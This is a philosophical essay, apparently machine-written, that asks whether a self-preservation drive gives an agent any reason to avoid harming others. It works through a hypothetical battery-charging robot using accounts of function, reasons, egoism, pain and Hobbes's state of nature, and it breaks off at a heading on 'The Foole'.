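# Whether a self-preservation drive gives an agent any reason to avoid harming others

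## What is a self-preservation drive, and what would count as a reason?

A self-preservation drive is a built-in tendency to act in ways that keep an agent in existence or in working order, whether or not the agent is aware of having it. Natural selection has given animals many such tendencies, and an engineer can give a simple one to a machine. Some philosophers have tried to derive concern for other lives from each creature's concern for its own, while others think that a drive to survive leads to prudence at most. Much of this disagreement depends on what people mean by "reason", "harm" and "concern", which are easiest to define by applying them to one very simple agent.

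Imagine a machine, the forager, that roams a fenced territory dotted with charging posts. Its builder gave it only one goal, which is to keep its battery charged. If the charge reaches zero, the forager loses its memory and never restarts. A second machine of the same make, the neighbour, works the same territory, and on some days there are too few working posts for both. The forager's plug also fits the neighbour's battery, so the forager can recharge by draining the neighbour completely. Does its drive to stay charged give it any reason not to?

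### What the drive consists of

The forager's drive needs a sensor that reads the charge, a range for the reading to stay in (say 40 to 90 per cent), and actions that correct departures from that range. Below 40 per cent the machine looks for current, and above 90 it unplugs. This is the standard cybernetic picture of a goal. Principia Cybernetica Web, a reference site on systems theory, illustrates it with a thermostat, which treats its setting as the goal state and cancels the effect of draughts and open windows. In living bodies this arrangement is called homeostasis.

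This picture is too broad, though. Under the usual behavioural test, which Bedau describes in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, a goal-directed system reaches its goal state from many starting points, and restoring forces bring it back when something deflects it. The forager passes this test, but so does a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom when pushed from any side, and nobody thinks the marble has a goal. Bedau considers a series of attempts to exclude the marble by requiring more complicated machinery, but they all fail. For instance, a pendulum with a steel bob swinging over a magnet has two independent restoring forces and has no more of a goal than a plain pendulum.

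Bedau's own explanation is that nothing benefits from the marble's being at the bottom of the bowl. If the same marble and bowl were an organ of balance inside an animal, their behaviour would serve a goal, because balance is good for the animal. If Bedau is right, we can't identify a goal by examining the forager's circuits alone. We also have to know who benefits from the charging, and that might be the machine's owner, just as the governor on a steam engine benefits the people who use the engine.

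Principia Cybernetica Web describes survival as the most fundamental goal of living things, built in by natural selection. Nietzsche denied this. In two passages translated in Dunkle's *Moral physiology and vivisection of the soul* (2018), he described living things as seeking above all to release strength and expand their power, with self-preservation as a frequent by-product that they often put at risk. Dunkle argues that Nietzsche was targeting Darwin's theory less than an older view, shared by Kant and physiologists such as Claude Bernard, that the processes of a living body work towards maintaining it. For the forager, at least, the builder has settled whether survival is the most fundamental goal.

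An end that an agent represents is different from a tendency that it merely has. Suppose one model of the forager simply turns towards the loudest electrical hum whenever its charge is low. Another stores the target charge, compares the current reading with it, and uses a map to choose a route. Both arrive at the posts, and an observer might not be able to tell them apart. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) gives a real example. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way. They appear to have planned the route, but experiments showed that they follow a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of vision.

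Okasha reports two tests that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed for telling the cases apart. The animal's behaviour must change when it stops wanting the outcome, and also when the link between act and outcome changes. For the first test, one could fill the forager's battery by hand and see whether it still goes to the post. For the second, one could switch the current to different posts and see whether it learns. Okasha considers the demand for causal learning too strict. He also points out that an inner representation need not be conscious, so a stored number that the machine compares with its present state may be enough.

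Each model, however, regulates a reading and does not represent its own survival. Okasha discusses a parallel in plankton that change their depth during the day. They respond to light, but the advantage that explains the habit is probably escape from predators. Similarly, the forager tracks its charge, though the purpose of the charge is survival. If its gauge were jammed at 80 per cent, it would sit idle beside a working charging post until it died.

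Either model can be called an agent in a broad sense, as long as the word isn't taken to imply that the model has reasons. An entry on agency in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reference work by academic philosophers, allows that beings incapable of intentional action can show genuine agency. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, adds that philosophers who start from human intentional action have trouble giving any positive account of simpler kinds of agency.

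### Reasons, motives and harm

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, though other considerations can outweigh it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, even if the embarrassment it would cause somebody is a stronger reason to keep quiet. So the claim that the forager has a reason to spare the neighbour is weaker than the claim that it ought to. With 2 per cent left and no live post within reach, it might have such a reason and a stronger one for plugging in.

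A motive is the state that moves an agent, whether or not anything counts in favour of what the agent then does. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She has not, so the consideration that moves him is not a reason to kill her (leaving aside whether infidelity could ever be one). A forager whose gauge has stuck at 10 per cent is in a similar position when it drains the neighbour's battery while its own is full. An agent can also have a reason without a motive. If the forager has reasons at all, a slow leak that no sensor registers gives it a reason to seek repair but no motive to do so.

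Philosophers disagree about how far an agent's reasons can depend on facts it is unable to find out. Judith Thomson imagined someone whose light switch, by a freak coincidence, will send a flash through a neighbour's house and burn the neighbour badly. Thomson held that this person ought not to flip the switch, though nobody could have foreseen the harm. Other philosophers reply that a fact bears on what one ought to do only if one is in a position to know it. This dispute matters for the forager, which has no sensor for anyone's charge except its own. On the stricter view, it could escape any requirement to spare the neighbour simply because its builder left out a sensor to save money.

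An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it serves an end the agent already has. If the posts stay live only while two machines visit them regularly, the forager has an instrumental reason to keep the neighbour running. It would lose that reason if a timer were installed that kept the posts live without the neighbour's visits.

To harm something is to make it worse off, which presupposes that it can be better or worse off in its own right. On Bedau's account, water is good for a plant only if the plant has interests of its own, independent of what anyone else wants from it, and the water promotes them. The plant need not take any interest in the water. The vortex in a draining bathtub also needs a steady supply of water to persist, but the water does it no good because it has no interests. Depriving another agent of what it needs to persist therefore harms that agent only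 if it has interests of its own, as the plant does. If it has none, like the vortex, the harm falls on whoever paid for it.

Anyone who denies that the forager has a good of its own must deny it of the neighbour too, because the two machines are of the same make. If neither has anything to lose when its battery runs down, there is no harm to the neighbour for the forager to avoid. The answers for agent and victim can differ only when the victim is a different sort of thing, such as a hedgehog.

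Moral concern means treating harm to another as counting against an act for that other's sake. This depends on the distinction between instrumental desires, which are for means to something else, and ultimate desires, which are for things wanted for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of someone who wants an espresso, believes the best one is on Main Street, and so wants to go to Main Street. The desire to go there is instrumental. A chain of instrumental desires must end in an ultimate one. If a forager leaves its neighbour alone because a dead machine would block the path to the posts, the chain ends in a desire for its own charge. Moral concern requires a chain that ends in a desire for the neighbour's sake. As built, the forager has only one ultimate desire, so anyone who credits it with moral concern has to explain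 where another came from.

Some ultimate desires are neither self-interested nor directed at anyone's welfare. The same entry mentions the desires for revenge and for the preservation of great art. If a forager also had a rule against plugging into other machines, and followed it for its own sake, it would reliably spare the neighbour without having any concern for the neighbour.

### Two kinds of egoism

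Psychological egoism is the claim that every agent ultimately desires only its own good. Rational egoism is the claim that an agent has reason to do only what serves its own good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* treats psychological egoism as an empirical claim about people's motives. Evidence such as a soldier throwing himself on a grenade to save others can count against it.

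The forager's builder designed it so that something close to psychological egoism is true of it. The match is not exact, because an agent can aim at its own states without aiming at its own good. Fieser (2001), in *Egoism vs. Altruism*, prefers to speak of "self-oriented" desires because people sometimes have self-destructive motives that are about themselves and do not benefit them. A forager that keeps charging an overheating battery because the reading is still below 90 per cent has a self-oriented end that does not benefit it.

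Neither form of egoism entails the other. A rational egoist can accept that the soldier acted to save his comrades but hold that he had no reason to do it. Someone else can accept that the forager pursues only charge but hold that it has a reason to spare the neighbour, even though its design prevents it from acting on that reason.

That combination is open only to people who reject a view associated with Bernard Williams. Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from motivations they already have. If an agent's only motivation concerns its own battery, all its reasons must derive from that concern. So for the forager, though perhaps not for people, Williams's condition nearly turns a fact about what motivates it into a limit on what reasons it can have.

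### From the drive to the neighbour in three steps

The argument that would take the forager from its drive to a reason for sparing the neighbour runs as follows.

1. The forager has a mechanism that keeps its charge in range, so running out of charge is bad for the forager.
2. Running out of charge is bad for the forager, so the forager has a reason to prevent it.
3. The forager has a reason to prevent its own loss of charge, so it has a reason not to bring the same loss on the neighbour.

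One can get off at any point. The marble in the bowl is a warning about step 1, since it too returns to a preferred state and nothing is bad for it. (What biological function or pain might add to the bare mechanism is a further matter.)

A houseplant shows how someone might accept step 1 but reject step 2. Drought is bad for the plant, but part of the role of reasons, on the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to figure in deliberation, and a plant never deliberates. Warren Quinn's example of a man with a brute disposition to turn on radios raises a similar doubt. The man turns on any radio he finds off, though he sees nothing to be said for having it on. He seems not to be acting for a reason, and the forager that follows the hum seems much like him. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, holds that an animal can have reasons of its own without conceptualising them, provided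 that its perceptions and intentions together guide its actions, so that it can fail, try again, and try other means to the same end. By this standard, the forager with the map has a better claim to having reasons, if its stored target counts as an intention.

Desire-based accounts of reasons also offer a way around step 1. On these accounts, a fact is a reason for an act if it helps explain why the act would achieve something the agent desires. For example, if Ronnie likes dancing, the fact that there will be dancing at the party is a reason for him to go. Likewise, if a stored target counts as a desire, the forager has a reason to plug in, whether or not charge is good for it. Value-based accounts, which tie reasons to good ends, still need step 1. However, a reason that comes from a desire extends only as far as the desire does, and the forager's desire concerns only its own battery.

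The rational egoist stops at step 3. The egoist grants that the forager has a reason to keep itself charged, but classifies it as agent-relative, meaning that the forager's reason is essentially about keeping *my* battery going. The neighbour has a matching reason about its own battery. An egoist can acknowledge both reasons without contradiction, just as a chess player can see which move would be wise for her opponent and hope that he misses it. The best-known defence of this position comes from the Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) quotes at length. He argued that the distinction between one individual and another is real and fundamental, and he did not see how anyone could prove that it should not be fundamental to what each has reason to pursue. His critics reply that everyone accepts that individuals are separate,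 but that this does not show that separateness matters in this way.

Someone can reject step 3 without being an egoist. They may think that the forager's interest in its own battery has no bearing on the neighbour, but that the neighbour's loss is a reason against draining the neighbour, independent of the forager's drive. Most people think about a drowning child this way, taking the fact that the child will otherwise drown as a reason in itself to help.

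### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether the drive *causes* the forager to spare the neighbour is a question about behaviour, which observers can settle by watching animals, people or simulated agents. A forager at 85 per cent will usually leave the neighbour alone because nothing in its programme makes it look for current. Biologists call an organism altruistic if it lowers its own fitness while raising that of others, and even an organism without a mind can meet that definition. Whether an agent spares or attacks others is therefore only weak evidence of whether it had a reason to spare them.

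An instrumental reason would be enough to show that the drive gives the forager *some* reason to spare the neighbour. Whether the drive gives it a *moral* reason is a harder question, because a moral reason would have to count, for the neighbour's sake, against draining its battery. An agent can have a moral reason without having moral concern, since it may fail to respond to the reasons it has. Suppose the neighbour has tipped onto its back in a ditch with half its charge left, and can neither help nor harm the forager, now or later. The forager no longer has any instrumental reason to leave the neighbour's battery alone, so if any reason remains, it has to come from what the draining would do to the neighbour.

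## Does a mechanism that avoids damage have a reason to avoid it?

The first two steps of the argument concern only the forager. The first is that damage is bad for the forager because it has a mechanism for avoiding it, and the second is that the forager therefore has a reason to avoid damage. Most people would accept both steps for a dog with a burnt paw, but hardly anyone would accept both for a thermostat. The two cases differ in several ways, and it matters which difference makes the steps acceptable.

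### From a thermostat to an animal in pain

A thermostat's setting has nothing to do with the device's own condition. The device would hold a room at 20 degrees even if air at that temperature were slowly corroding its contacts.

A withdrawal reflex protects the body. When someone touches a hot pan, signals travel from the skin to the spinal cord and straight back to the arm muscles, and the hand often jerks away before the person feels any pain. Similar reflexes can still work in the legs of someone who has lost all feeling in them after a spinal injury. If such a leg pulls away from a flame, the person may be glad, but it would be odd to say that the leg had a reason to avoid the flame.

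A bacterium that swims up a sugar gradient uses the sugar it reaches to rebuild itself, including the parts it swims with. A thermostat without power stops and starts again when someone restores the power, but a bacterium that goes without food for long enough falls apart.

The dog's burn feels unpleasant to it, whereas a bacterium short of sugar probably feels nothing. The dog also limps, licks its paw and avoids the stove afterwards, though a machine without feelings could do all of that.

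The forager is hard to place in this series. It keeps itself charged, and it can be lost for good, since it never restarts once its charge reaches zero. But somebody else chose its target, and none of the energy it takes from the posts goes into replacing a worn wheel.

### Function as the outcome of selection

Damage counts as a failure only by some standard, and the obvious candidate is the mechanism's function, or what it is for. *Rethinking Biological Functions*, an online overview, describes two accounts of function that have dominated the philosophical literature since the 1980s. On one of these, the causal role account, a function is any causal role that a part plays within a complex system. This definition is too broad to supply a standard, because even a jammed gauge plays a causal role in the forager's death. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) object in *An Organizational Account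 of Biological Functions* that such accounts can't properly separate functioning from malfunctioning.

The rival account defines function by history. Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Hearts, for example, are there because they pump blood. Christopher Boorse replied with the example of a leaking gas hose. The gas knocks out the scientist who would otherwise have mended the leak. The leak is therefore there because it lets out gas, yet nobody thinks that letting out gas is its function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided such cases by defining a part's function as the effect for which natural selection favoured earlier parts of the same type. A heart also makes a thumping noise, but selection favoured hearts for pumping, so a heart that thumps without pumping is malfunctioning.

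By this standard, a withdrawal reflex that leaves the hand on the pan has failed. However, the standard applies to the reflex, and an animal can be harmed when its parts do exactly what selection favoured them for. When a honeybee stings a mammal, the barbed sting works properly, but it lodges in the skin and tears out of the bee, which dies. So a part's failing is not the same as something being bad for the agent, and step 1 requires the latter.

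The gap is wider in a machine. Wright's definition fits a designer's choices as well as natural selection, since the forager's charge sensor is there because it sends the machine to the posts. Millikan also allows artefacts to derive functions from their makers' purposes. But if the builder had wanted a machine that ran itself flat by noon every day, perhaps to test batteries, a reading of zero would have been a success. The standard depends on what the builder wanted, which may have nothing to do with any good of the forager's.

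The strongest objection to the historical account is that it makes a thing's function irrelevant to how the thing works now. Mossio and colleagues take this objection from Christensen and Bickhard, who call the problem epiphenomenalism. If a storm in a scrapyard threw together an exact duplicate of the forager, the duplicate would seek out the posts just as the original does and would die in the same way without them. But on the historical account, its sensor would have no function and couldn't malfunction, because the duplicate has no history of selection or design. Defenders of the account accept this kind of result, arguing that only history can separate a proper function from a lucky benefit, such as the nose's usefulness for holding up spectacles. That may be enough for biologists who want to know why a trait exists. It helps much less with step 1, because if running flat is bad for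 the original forager, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be bad for the duplicate too.

### Systems that maintain themselves

Mossio and colleagues look for the standard in a system's present organisation. One of their simplest examples is a candle flame. The flame keeps the temperature high enough to burn wax vapour, vaporises more wax, and creates an air current that brings in oxygen and carries off waste. It therefore maintains the conditions for the burning that produces it, a kind of circular dependence they call organisational closure. A system with closure must behave in a certain way to continue existing, and in their view this makes the conditions of its existence the norms of its activity.

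Closure isn't enough to give the parts of a system functions, since everything in a flame contributes to a single overall pattern. Functions also require differentiation, which means that the system produces distinct structures that help to maintain it in different ways. A trait therefore has a function if it meets three conditions:

1. It contributes to maintaining the organisation of the system.
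2. The organisation of the system produces and maintains the trait.
3. The system is differentiated.

The heart meets all three conditions. It keeps the body alive by pumping blood, the body builds and feeds it, and the body contains many other organs with other jobs. Oxygen meets the first condition but not the second, because the body doesn't produce it, so Mossio and colleagues class it as useful but not functional. A function need not be indispensable. People can live without sight, but they have to find new ways to get around and find food, which on this account is a shift to a different regime of self-maintenance.

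This standard is closer to a self-preservation drive than the historical one, because it concerns whether the system lasts. A bacterium's swimming has a function if it helps maintain the bacterium that produces the swimming machinery, whatever that bacterium's ancestors did. By this standard, an organism's reproductive organs have no function for that organism, since they do nothing to keep it alive. Mossio and colleagues accept this and suggest that reproductive organs may serve a larger system that persists through the generations, but they admit that no one has yet worked out a theory of such systems.

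They leave artefacts to later work, but their conditions can be applied to the forager. Its sensor and wheels help keep it running, so they meet the first condition. However, a factory made them and the forager can't replace them, so they fail the second. They are useful to the forager as oxygen is useful to an animal. The map may be an exception. If the forager draws the map as it travels and needs power to remember it, the map helps bring in charge and the charge preserves the map, which could arguably count as a small degree of closure.

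It is doubtful that even full closure would make breakdown bad for a system. Closure excludes the marble in the bowl, because rolling does nothing to keep the marble in existence. But it includes the flame, and the reasoning of Mossio and colleagues implies that a flame has norms of its own, even though its parts have no functions. If so, blowing out a candle stops the flame from meeting its norms, yet does nothing bad to it. Justin Garson has raised the related objection that closure occurs in many simple systems that nobody thinks are alive.

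The word "must" is conditional here. A flame must stay hot if it is to go on burning, and a tumour must attract blood vessels if it is to go on growing, but it doesn't follow that the burning or the growing ought to continue. Adding more kinds of parts complicates the condition but doesn't remove it. In *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness*, Moosavi tries to get further by using the organisational account to defend a concept of function based on an organism's flourishing. Her aim is to support the neo-Aristotelian view that plants and animals have a natural goodness of which moral goodness is one instance. But an account that starts from flourishing already assumes that the organism has a good, which is what step 1 was supposed to establish.

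### Self-production and concern

Enactivists, who explain mind and meaning through the activity of living bodies, think that every living thing has a good of its own simply because it is alive. They start from autopoiesis, or self-production, a concept that the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the early 1970s to describe the living cell. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces components, and these components regenerate the network and set the system apart from its surroundings as a unit. For example, a cell's metabolism makes the membrane that holds the metabolism together.

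Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, draw a much larger conclusion from this loop than Mossio and colleagues do. They build on the philosopher Hans Jonas's idea that an organism's existence is its own achievement, and argue that a self-producing system has two purposes, to maintain its own identity and, in doing so, to give its surroundings a meaning. Sucrose, for example, is food only for something like a bacterium that swims towards it and uses it to keep itself going. The things a bacterium meets therefore have a positive or negative value for it, which shows in whether it approaches or escapes them. If this is right, step 1 succeeds for every living cell, and step 2 nearly does, since Weber and Varela describe organisms as subjects with purposes.

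Di Paolo (2005) argued in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* that self-production alone can't explain how a system could be doing badly while still alive, because a system either goes on producing itself or stops. He added adaptivity, the capacity to detect that a change is carrying the system towards the limit of what it can survive and to counteract the change in time. With adaptivity, a bacterium running short of sugar can be in a worse state than one with plenty, even though both are equally alive. Barandiaran and Moreno argue that adaptivity requires a regulatory subsystem that works with some independence from the rest of the organism.

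The forager has something very like adaptivity. It starts looking for current at 40 per cent, well before its charge reaches zero, from which it can't recover. But it lacks self-production, so on the enactivist view it has no concern of its own. Weber and Varela note that Jonas found talk of regulation in the cybernetic style inadequate for a similar reason. An engineer could narrow the difference by giving the forager a workshop in which it made its own wheels, sensors and batteries, and the workshop's own parts. An enactivist might then have to grant that running flat mattered to the forager. A sceptic would reply that it had only acquired more machinery.

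Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, ask whose goals a machine pursues when it achieves the ones it was given. They propose machines that regulate their own condition in a process resembling homeostasis, and suggest that under certain conditions such machines might gain a source of motivation akin to feelings. A designer's choice to install a goal of self-preservation doesn't by itself stop that goal from being the machine's own. A bacterium didn't choose its goal either, and if an outside origin disqualified an end from being the agent's own, no animal would have ends of its own. A stronger objection is that the forager's staying charged may serve its builder's further purposes, whereas natural selection has no purposes. Even that doesn't show that the forager lacks a good, since a farmer's purposes don't stop a cow from having one.

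The main difficulty for enactivists is showing that a system that produces itself also has concern for itself. Weber and Varela write that self-production is "already and inevitably a self-affirmation", but they concede that one can describe the loop of metabolism and membrane entirely from the outside, as most biochemists do. That description seems to leave out no event in the cell, so enactivists need to explain why we should add that the cell affirms itself. The original theory of autopoiesis explained how organisms and their environments affect each other, and *Living systems*, a critique of enactivism from within the tradition, argues that such dynamics don't justify talk of purposes. People naturally see a struggling bacterium as wanting to live, possibly because they project their own wish to live onto it.

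Weber and Varela say that a multicellular organism isn't an autopoietic unit in its own right, because it doesn't construct itself the way a cell does. It inherits autonomy and the ability to make sense of things through its nervous system. So the argument applies most directly to a single cell, where the claim of concern is hardest to believe, and needs further support for a dog, where almost everyone already accepts it.

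### From a standard to a reason

Even if running out of energy is bad for the bacterium, and perhaps for the forager, in the way that drought is bad for a plant, Step 2 still needs an argument that this gives them a reason to avoid it. The drive might supply that reason, since a bacterium moves towards what it needs. Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on radios is a good test of this.

Quinn stipulated that the man's state is only a disposition to turn on radios, and that he isn't trying to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that his behaviour is more than a reflex. He enters a room when he believes there are radios inside, and stays out when he believes someone has wired them to explosives. Quinn concluded that the state might explain why the man turned on a particular radio, but "it does not make the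 act sensible".

A forager with the same map and the same method of comparing a stored value with a present reading could instead try to keep every radio in its territory switched on. If the machinery gave the original forager a reason to recharge, it would give this one a reason to turn on radios. Anyone who finds recharging sensible but turning on radios absurd is probably assuming that survival is good for the forager and that switched-on radios are not. If we consider the two drives only as dispositions, a drive to survive gives no more reason to act than a drive to turn on radios.

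Smithies and Weiss defend Quinn's verdict by arguing that you have a reason to do something only if it would be rational for you, on reflection, to believe that you have one. However long the radio man reflects, he can find nothing in favour of turning on radios. He doesn't enjoy it, it benefits nobody, and he has to watch his own behaviour even to discover that he has the disposition.

Smithies and Weiss think some creatures that can't reflect still meet this requirement. They compare Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson, who have the same evidence that Moriarty is the murderer. The evidence makes it rational for both to believe that he is, though only Holmes can work this out. Likewise, a hungry animal can have a reason to look for food without being able to think that it has one.

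Their argument covers only subjective reasons, which depend on the information available to the agent. It leaves open whether the forager has a reason to repair a slow leak that no sensor registers. Someone who thinks that losing charge is bad for the forager could say that the leak gives it a reason that doesn't depend on its information. But then the plant has the same sort of reason to seek water, which again raises the doubt about crediting reasons to things that never deliberate.

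### What defenders of desire-based reasons can reply

Quinn's case is a problem for anyone who thinks that reasons come from desires, if a desire is just a disposition to act. The boldest reply is to accept that the radio man has a reason and explain why he seems not to. People often say there is "no reason" to do something when they mean there is no reason worth acting on. Smithies and Weiss give this reply for Donald Davidson's example of a man with a yen to drink a can of paint. They say the yen does give him a reason, but the prospect of being sick heavily outweighs it. The reply is less convincing for the radio man, because turning on the radios still seems pointless even if we suppose it has no downside for him. The reply would also make reasons very easy to create, since an engineer could give the forager a reason to do anything by changing one stored number.

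The alternative is to deny that the radio man has a desire. Mark Schroeder takes desires to be dispositions to be moved by considerations that strike us as salient, so the radio man might lack a desire because nothing about the radios strikes him as salient. Smithies and Weiss reply that the thought of radios upstairs could seize his attention and send him up there without his feeling any attraction to turning them on. The forager raises a similar problem. Its builder could easily make a low reading interrupt every other task until the machine found a post, but it isn't clear why adding an interrupt to a disposition would give the machine a reason.

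Michael Smith suggests that the radio man is missing something else, because he wouldn't like it if the radios were on. Smithies and Weiss think this is close, but that the relevant feeling is attraction beforehand rather than enjoyment afterward. If someone feels drawn to retirement, that attraction gives them a reason to save for it, even if they later find it boring. In their view, a basic desire, one that rests on no further reason, is a disposition to feel attracted to something or averse to its absence. The forager probably has no such feelings, so on this theory it has no basic desire for charge and can't use the way around step 1 that desire-based accounts seemed to offer.

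Quinn himself concluded instead that someone acts for a reason only if they think they are heading towards something good or away from something bad. Smithies and Weiss object that infants and animals have reasons without having the concepts needed to think this. They add that an irrational belief that radios are worth turning on would not give the radio man a reason either.

One could also say that the radio man has no reason because there is nothing good about having the radios on. If so, survival might well be different, provided that step 1 succeeds. But the reason would then come from the good of surviving, not from the drive. A creature that had as much to lose but no drive to save itself would have the same reason and lack only the motive. Anyone who accepts this explanation has given up the idea that a self-preservation drive in itself gives an agent reasons.

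### Whether felt pain closes the gap

A dog with its paw on a hot stove is disposed to pull away, but unlike the radio man, it also feels something awful, and this seems to give it a reason to pull away. Smithies and Weiss hold that such feelings provide reasons because of what they feel like. On their account, an unpleasant experience presents its object in a negative light, which counts against leaving things as they are. To separate the feeling from the motivation, they borrow David Lewis's imaginary madman, who feels pain as we do but has no motivation to get rid of it. They hold that he still has a reason to get rid of it.

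Pain looks much less suited to this role on the philosopher Colin Klein's theory. Fulkerson's *What the Body Commands*, a review of Klein's 2015 book of the same name, explains that Klein thinks a pain is a standing command rather than information about damage to the body. The pain in a sprained ankle, for instance, is a command to keep weight off the ankle. In a post called *Pain vs Suffering*, Klein adds that a command is not intrinsically bad, so pains need not hurt. Most do, but he thinks the hurting is a separate state that people confuse with the pain because the two usually come together.

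Klein's evidence includes people who feel pain without minding it. Patients on morphine sometimes report that they still feel pain but it no longer bothers them. In pain asymbolia, a rare condition that can follow brain damage, people say that a pinprick is painful and yet may smile at it and make no effort to pull away. In *Imperativism*, Klein explains such cases by saying that these people no longer accept their body's authority, so its commands continue but don't motivate them. He predicts that people will stop minding pain only when this authority has generally broken down, which he thinks shows up as a feeling of dissociation. Some other philosophers think that pain is unpleasant by its nature, so these patients can't be having ordinary pain without minding it. Others accept that pain can occur without unpleasantness, but doubt that a command is enough to make something a pain.

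If Klein is right that pain is a command, pain alone doesn't give us a reason to avoid damage, because a command by itself is no more a reason than the radio man's disposition is. A doctor's order to rest an ankle usually gives the patient a reason to rest it, but the same order from a passing stranger may not, because the stranger may lack the doctor's authority. The best case for the body's authority is that obeying its commands tends to keep the body intact. But that gives us a reason to obey only if keeping the body intact is good for us or serves something we want. Klein notes that people keep obeying commands they know to be silly, such as those from a phantom limb. This shows how strongly the commands move us, but there seems to be little reason to protect a limb that isn't there.

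An engineer could also easily build a command into the forager. When its charge falls below 40 per cent, a signal could override its other tasks and direct it to the nearest post. This might meet a loose version of Klein's description, but nobody would think that the signal hurt, so it would not answer the doubts about the forager's reasons.

If any state in the series from the thermostat onwards gives an agent a reason, pain does. A dog in agony very plausibly has a reason to make the agony stop, and that reason doesn't depend on any theory of function or on whether the dog can think about its own good.

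However, suffering most directly gives a reason to end the suffering, which may or may not involve avoiding damage. A splint helps protect a broken leg, but a painkiller may do more for how it feels. In his book, Klein explains the hurting as a further command, directed at the pain itself, to stop having it. Someone who took the painkiller and then walked on the leg would obey that command, taken literally. The two kinds of reason can even conflict, since a person whose pain can't be treated may have a reason to end it that is also a reason against staying alive.

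A person with asymbolia doesn't mind having her hand in a flame, but she presumably has a reason to take it out, since she will want to use it tomorrow. Her reason to avoid damage comes from what the hand is worth to her, and pain would only have made her notice the damage sooner. So an animal that suffers has both a reason to avoid what hurts and a reason to keep a body that it needs for other things. These are usually reasons for the same act, which may be why they are easy to confuse.

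Suppose both steps succeed for the dog. Then it has a reason to keep its paw off the stove, namely that the burn would hurt it and leave it lame. Something else might outweigh this reason. If the dog could get away from the stove only by knocking the cat against it, nothing in the argument so far would give the dog a reason not to.

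## When does an agent's own survival require it to spare others?

Harming others is often dangerous, so an agent with a reason to stay alive often has an instrumental reason not to do it. A dog that knocks a cat against a hot stove, for example, may well get clawed. If this instrumental reason is strong enough to rule out harming others, step 3 succeeds for the forager even if it has no concern for its neighbour. Moehler (2014) links this instrumental approach to morality most closely with the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, and names David Gauthier as its most prominent recent defender. Neither man's argument relies on agents caring about each other. So suppose that steps 1 and 2 succeed for the forager, and that keeping itself charged is the only thing it has a basic reason to do.

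### Why the drive can be a reason to attack

Jacobs (2010) points out in *The Ancient Notion of Self-Preservation in the Theories of Hobbes and Spinoza* that self-preservation is the foundation of Hobbes's account of human nature. Yet Hobbes first derives from it a reason to attack other people.

Hobbes begins chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651) by arguing that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Because people are about equally able, they are about equally hopeful of getting what they want. If two of them want something they can't both have, they become enemies, and each tries to destroy or subdue the other.

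Distrust, which Hobbes calls "diffidence", makes this worse. Someone who has planted a field knows that others may band together to take it from him, along with his life. Hobbes thinks his most reasonable protection is to strike first and overpower everyone he can, until nobody left is strong enough to threaten him. This is "no more than his own conservation requireth". Some people also conquer more than their safety requires, for the pleasure of it. They force even people with modest ambitions to expand, because those who only defend themselves won't last long.

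Fear can give an agent reason to attack even when neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. Suppose the forager and the neighbour meet at a charging post. If both keep the peace, each adds three days to its life expectancy, which is the best outcome for both. A machine that attacks a peaceful one adds only two days, because fighting wastes charge. If both attack, each adds one day, and a machine that keeps the peace while the other attacks adds none. But if the forager thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the neighbour will attack, keeping the peace adds an average of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 days, while attacking adds 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 days, so the forager does better to attack. The neighbour can make the same calculation, and if each machine knows that the other is making it, each has more to fear.

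Hobbes calls this condition war even when nobody is fighting. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days. He holds that in such a war nothing is unjust and everyone has a right to everything, "even to one another's body". So when the forager drains the neighbour out of fear, Hobbes would say that its drive gives it reason to do this and that it wrongs nobody.

Hobbes did notice that some animals, such as bees and ants, live together peacefully with no ruler to frighten them. He explains that they don't compete for honour, can't mislead each other with words, and promote the common good by following their private inclinations, because their private good is the same as the common good. The forager, like a bee, has no interest in honour. But on days when there are too few working posts, what is good for it differs from what is good for the neighbour, and that is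 enough to start the quarrel.

### When survival requires peace

War is also very bad for survival, and Hobbes uses this to argue for peace in chapter 14. He defines a law of nature as a general rule, discovered by reason, that forbids people to do anything that destroys their lives or their means of preserving them. The first law requires everyone to seek peace as far as they have hope of obtaining it, and otherwise to use every advantage of war. The second requires each person to give up the right to everything, provided that others do too, and to be content with as much liberty against others as he would allow them against himself.

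Hobbes writes that if others won't give up their right, nobody has a reason to give up his own, since he would only be making himself their prey. Likewise, when two parties agree to do something for each other and no power exists to enforce the agreement, whoever performs first betrays himself to his enemy. At the end of chapter 15, Hobbes generalizes that the laws of nature always bind a person to want peace, but bind him to act peacefully only when he has enough security that others will do the same. Someone who has that security and still refuses to act peacefully is seeking war, and therefore his own destruction.

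To survive, then, the forager should prepare to fight if it can't tell what its neighbour will do, but leave the neighbour alone if it can be confident that the neighbour will do the same. Hobbes's way of producing that confidence was a sovereign powerful enough to make everyone afraid of breaking the peace. In chapter 15, *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, he requires the punishment for breaking an agreement to be greater than the benefit anyone expects from breaking it. He says that the laws of nature are only "improperly" called laws, because they are really conclusions about what keeps people alive.

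### The Foole

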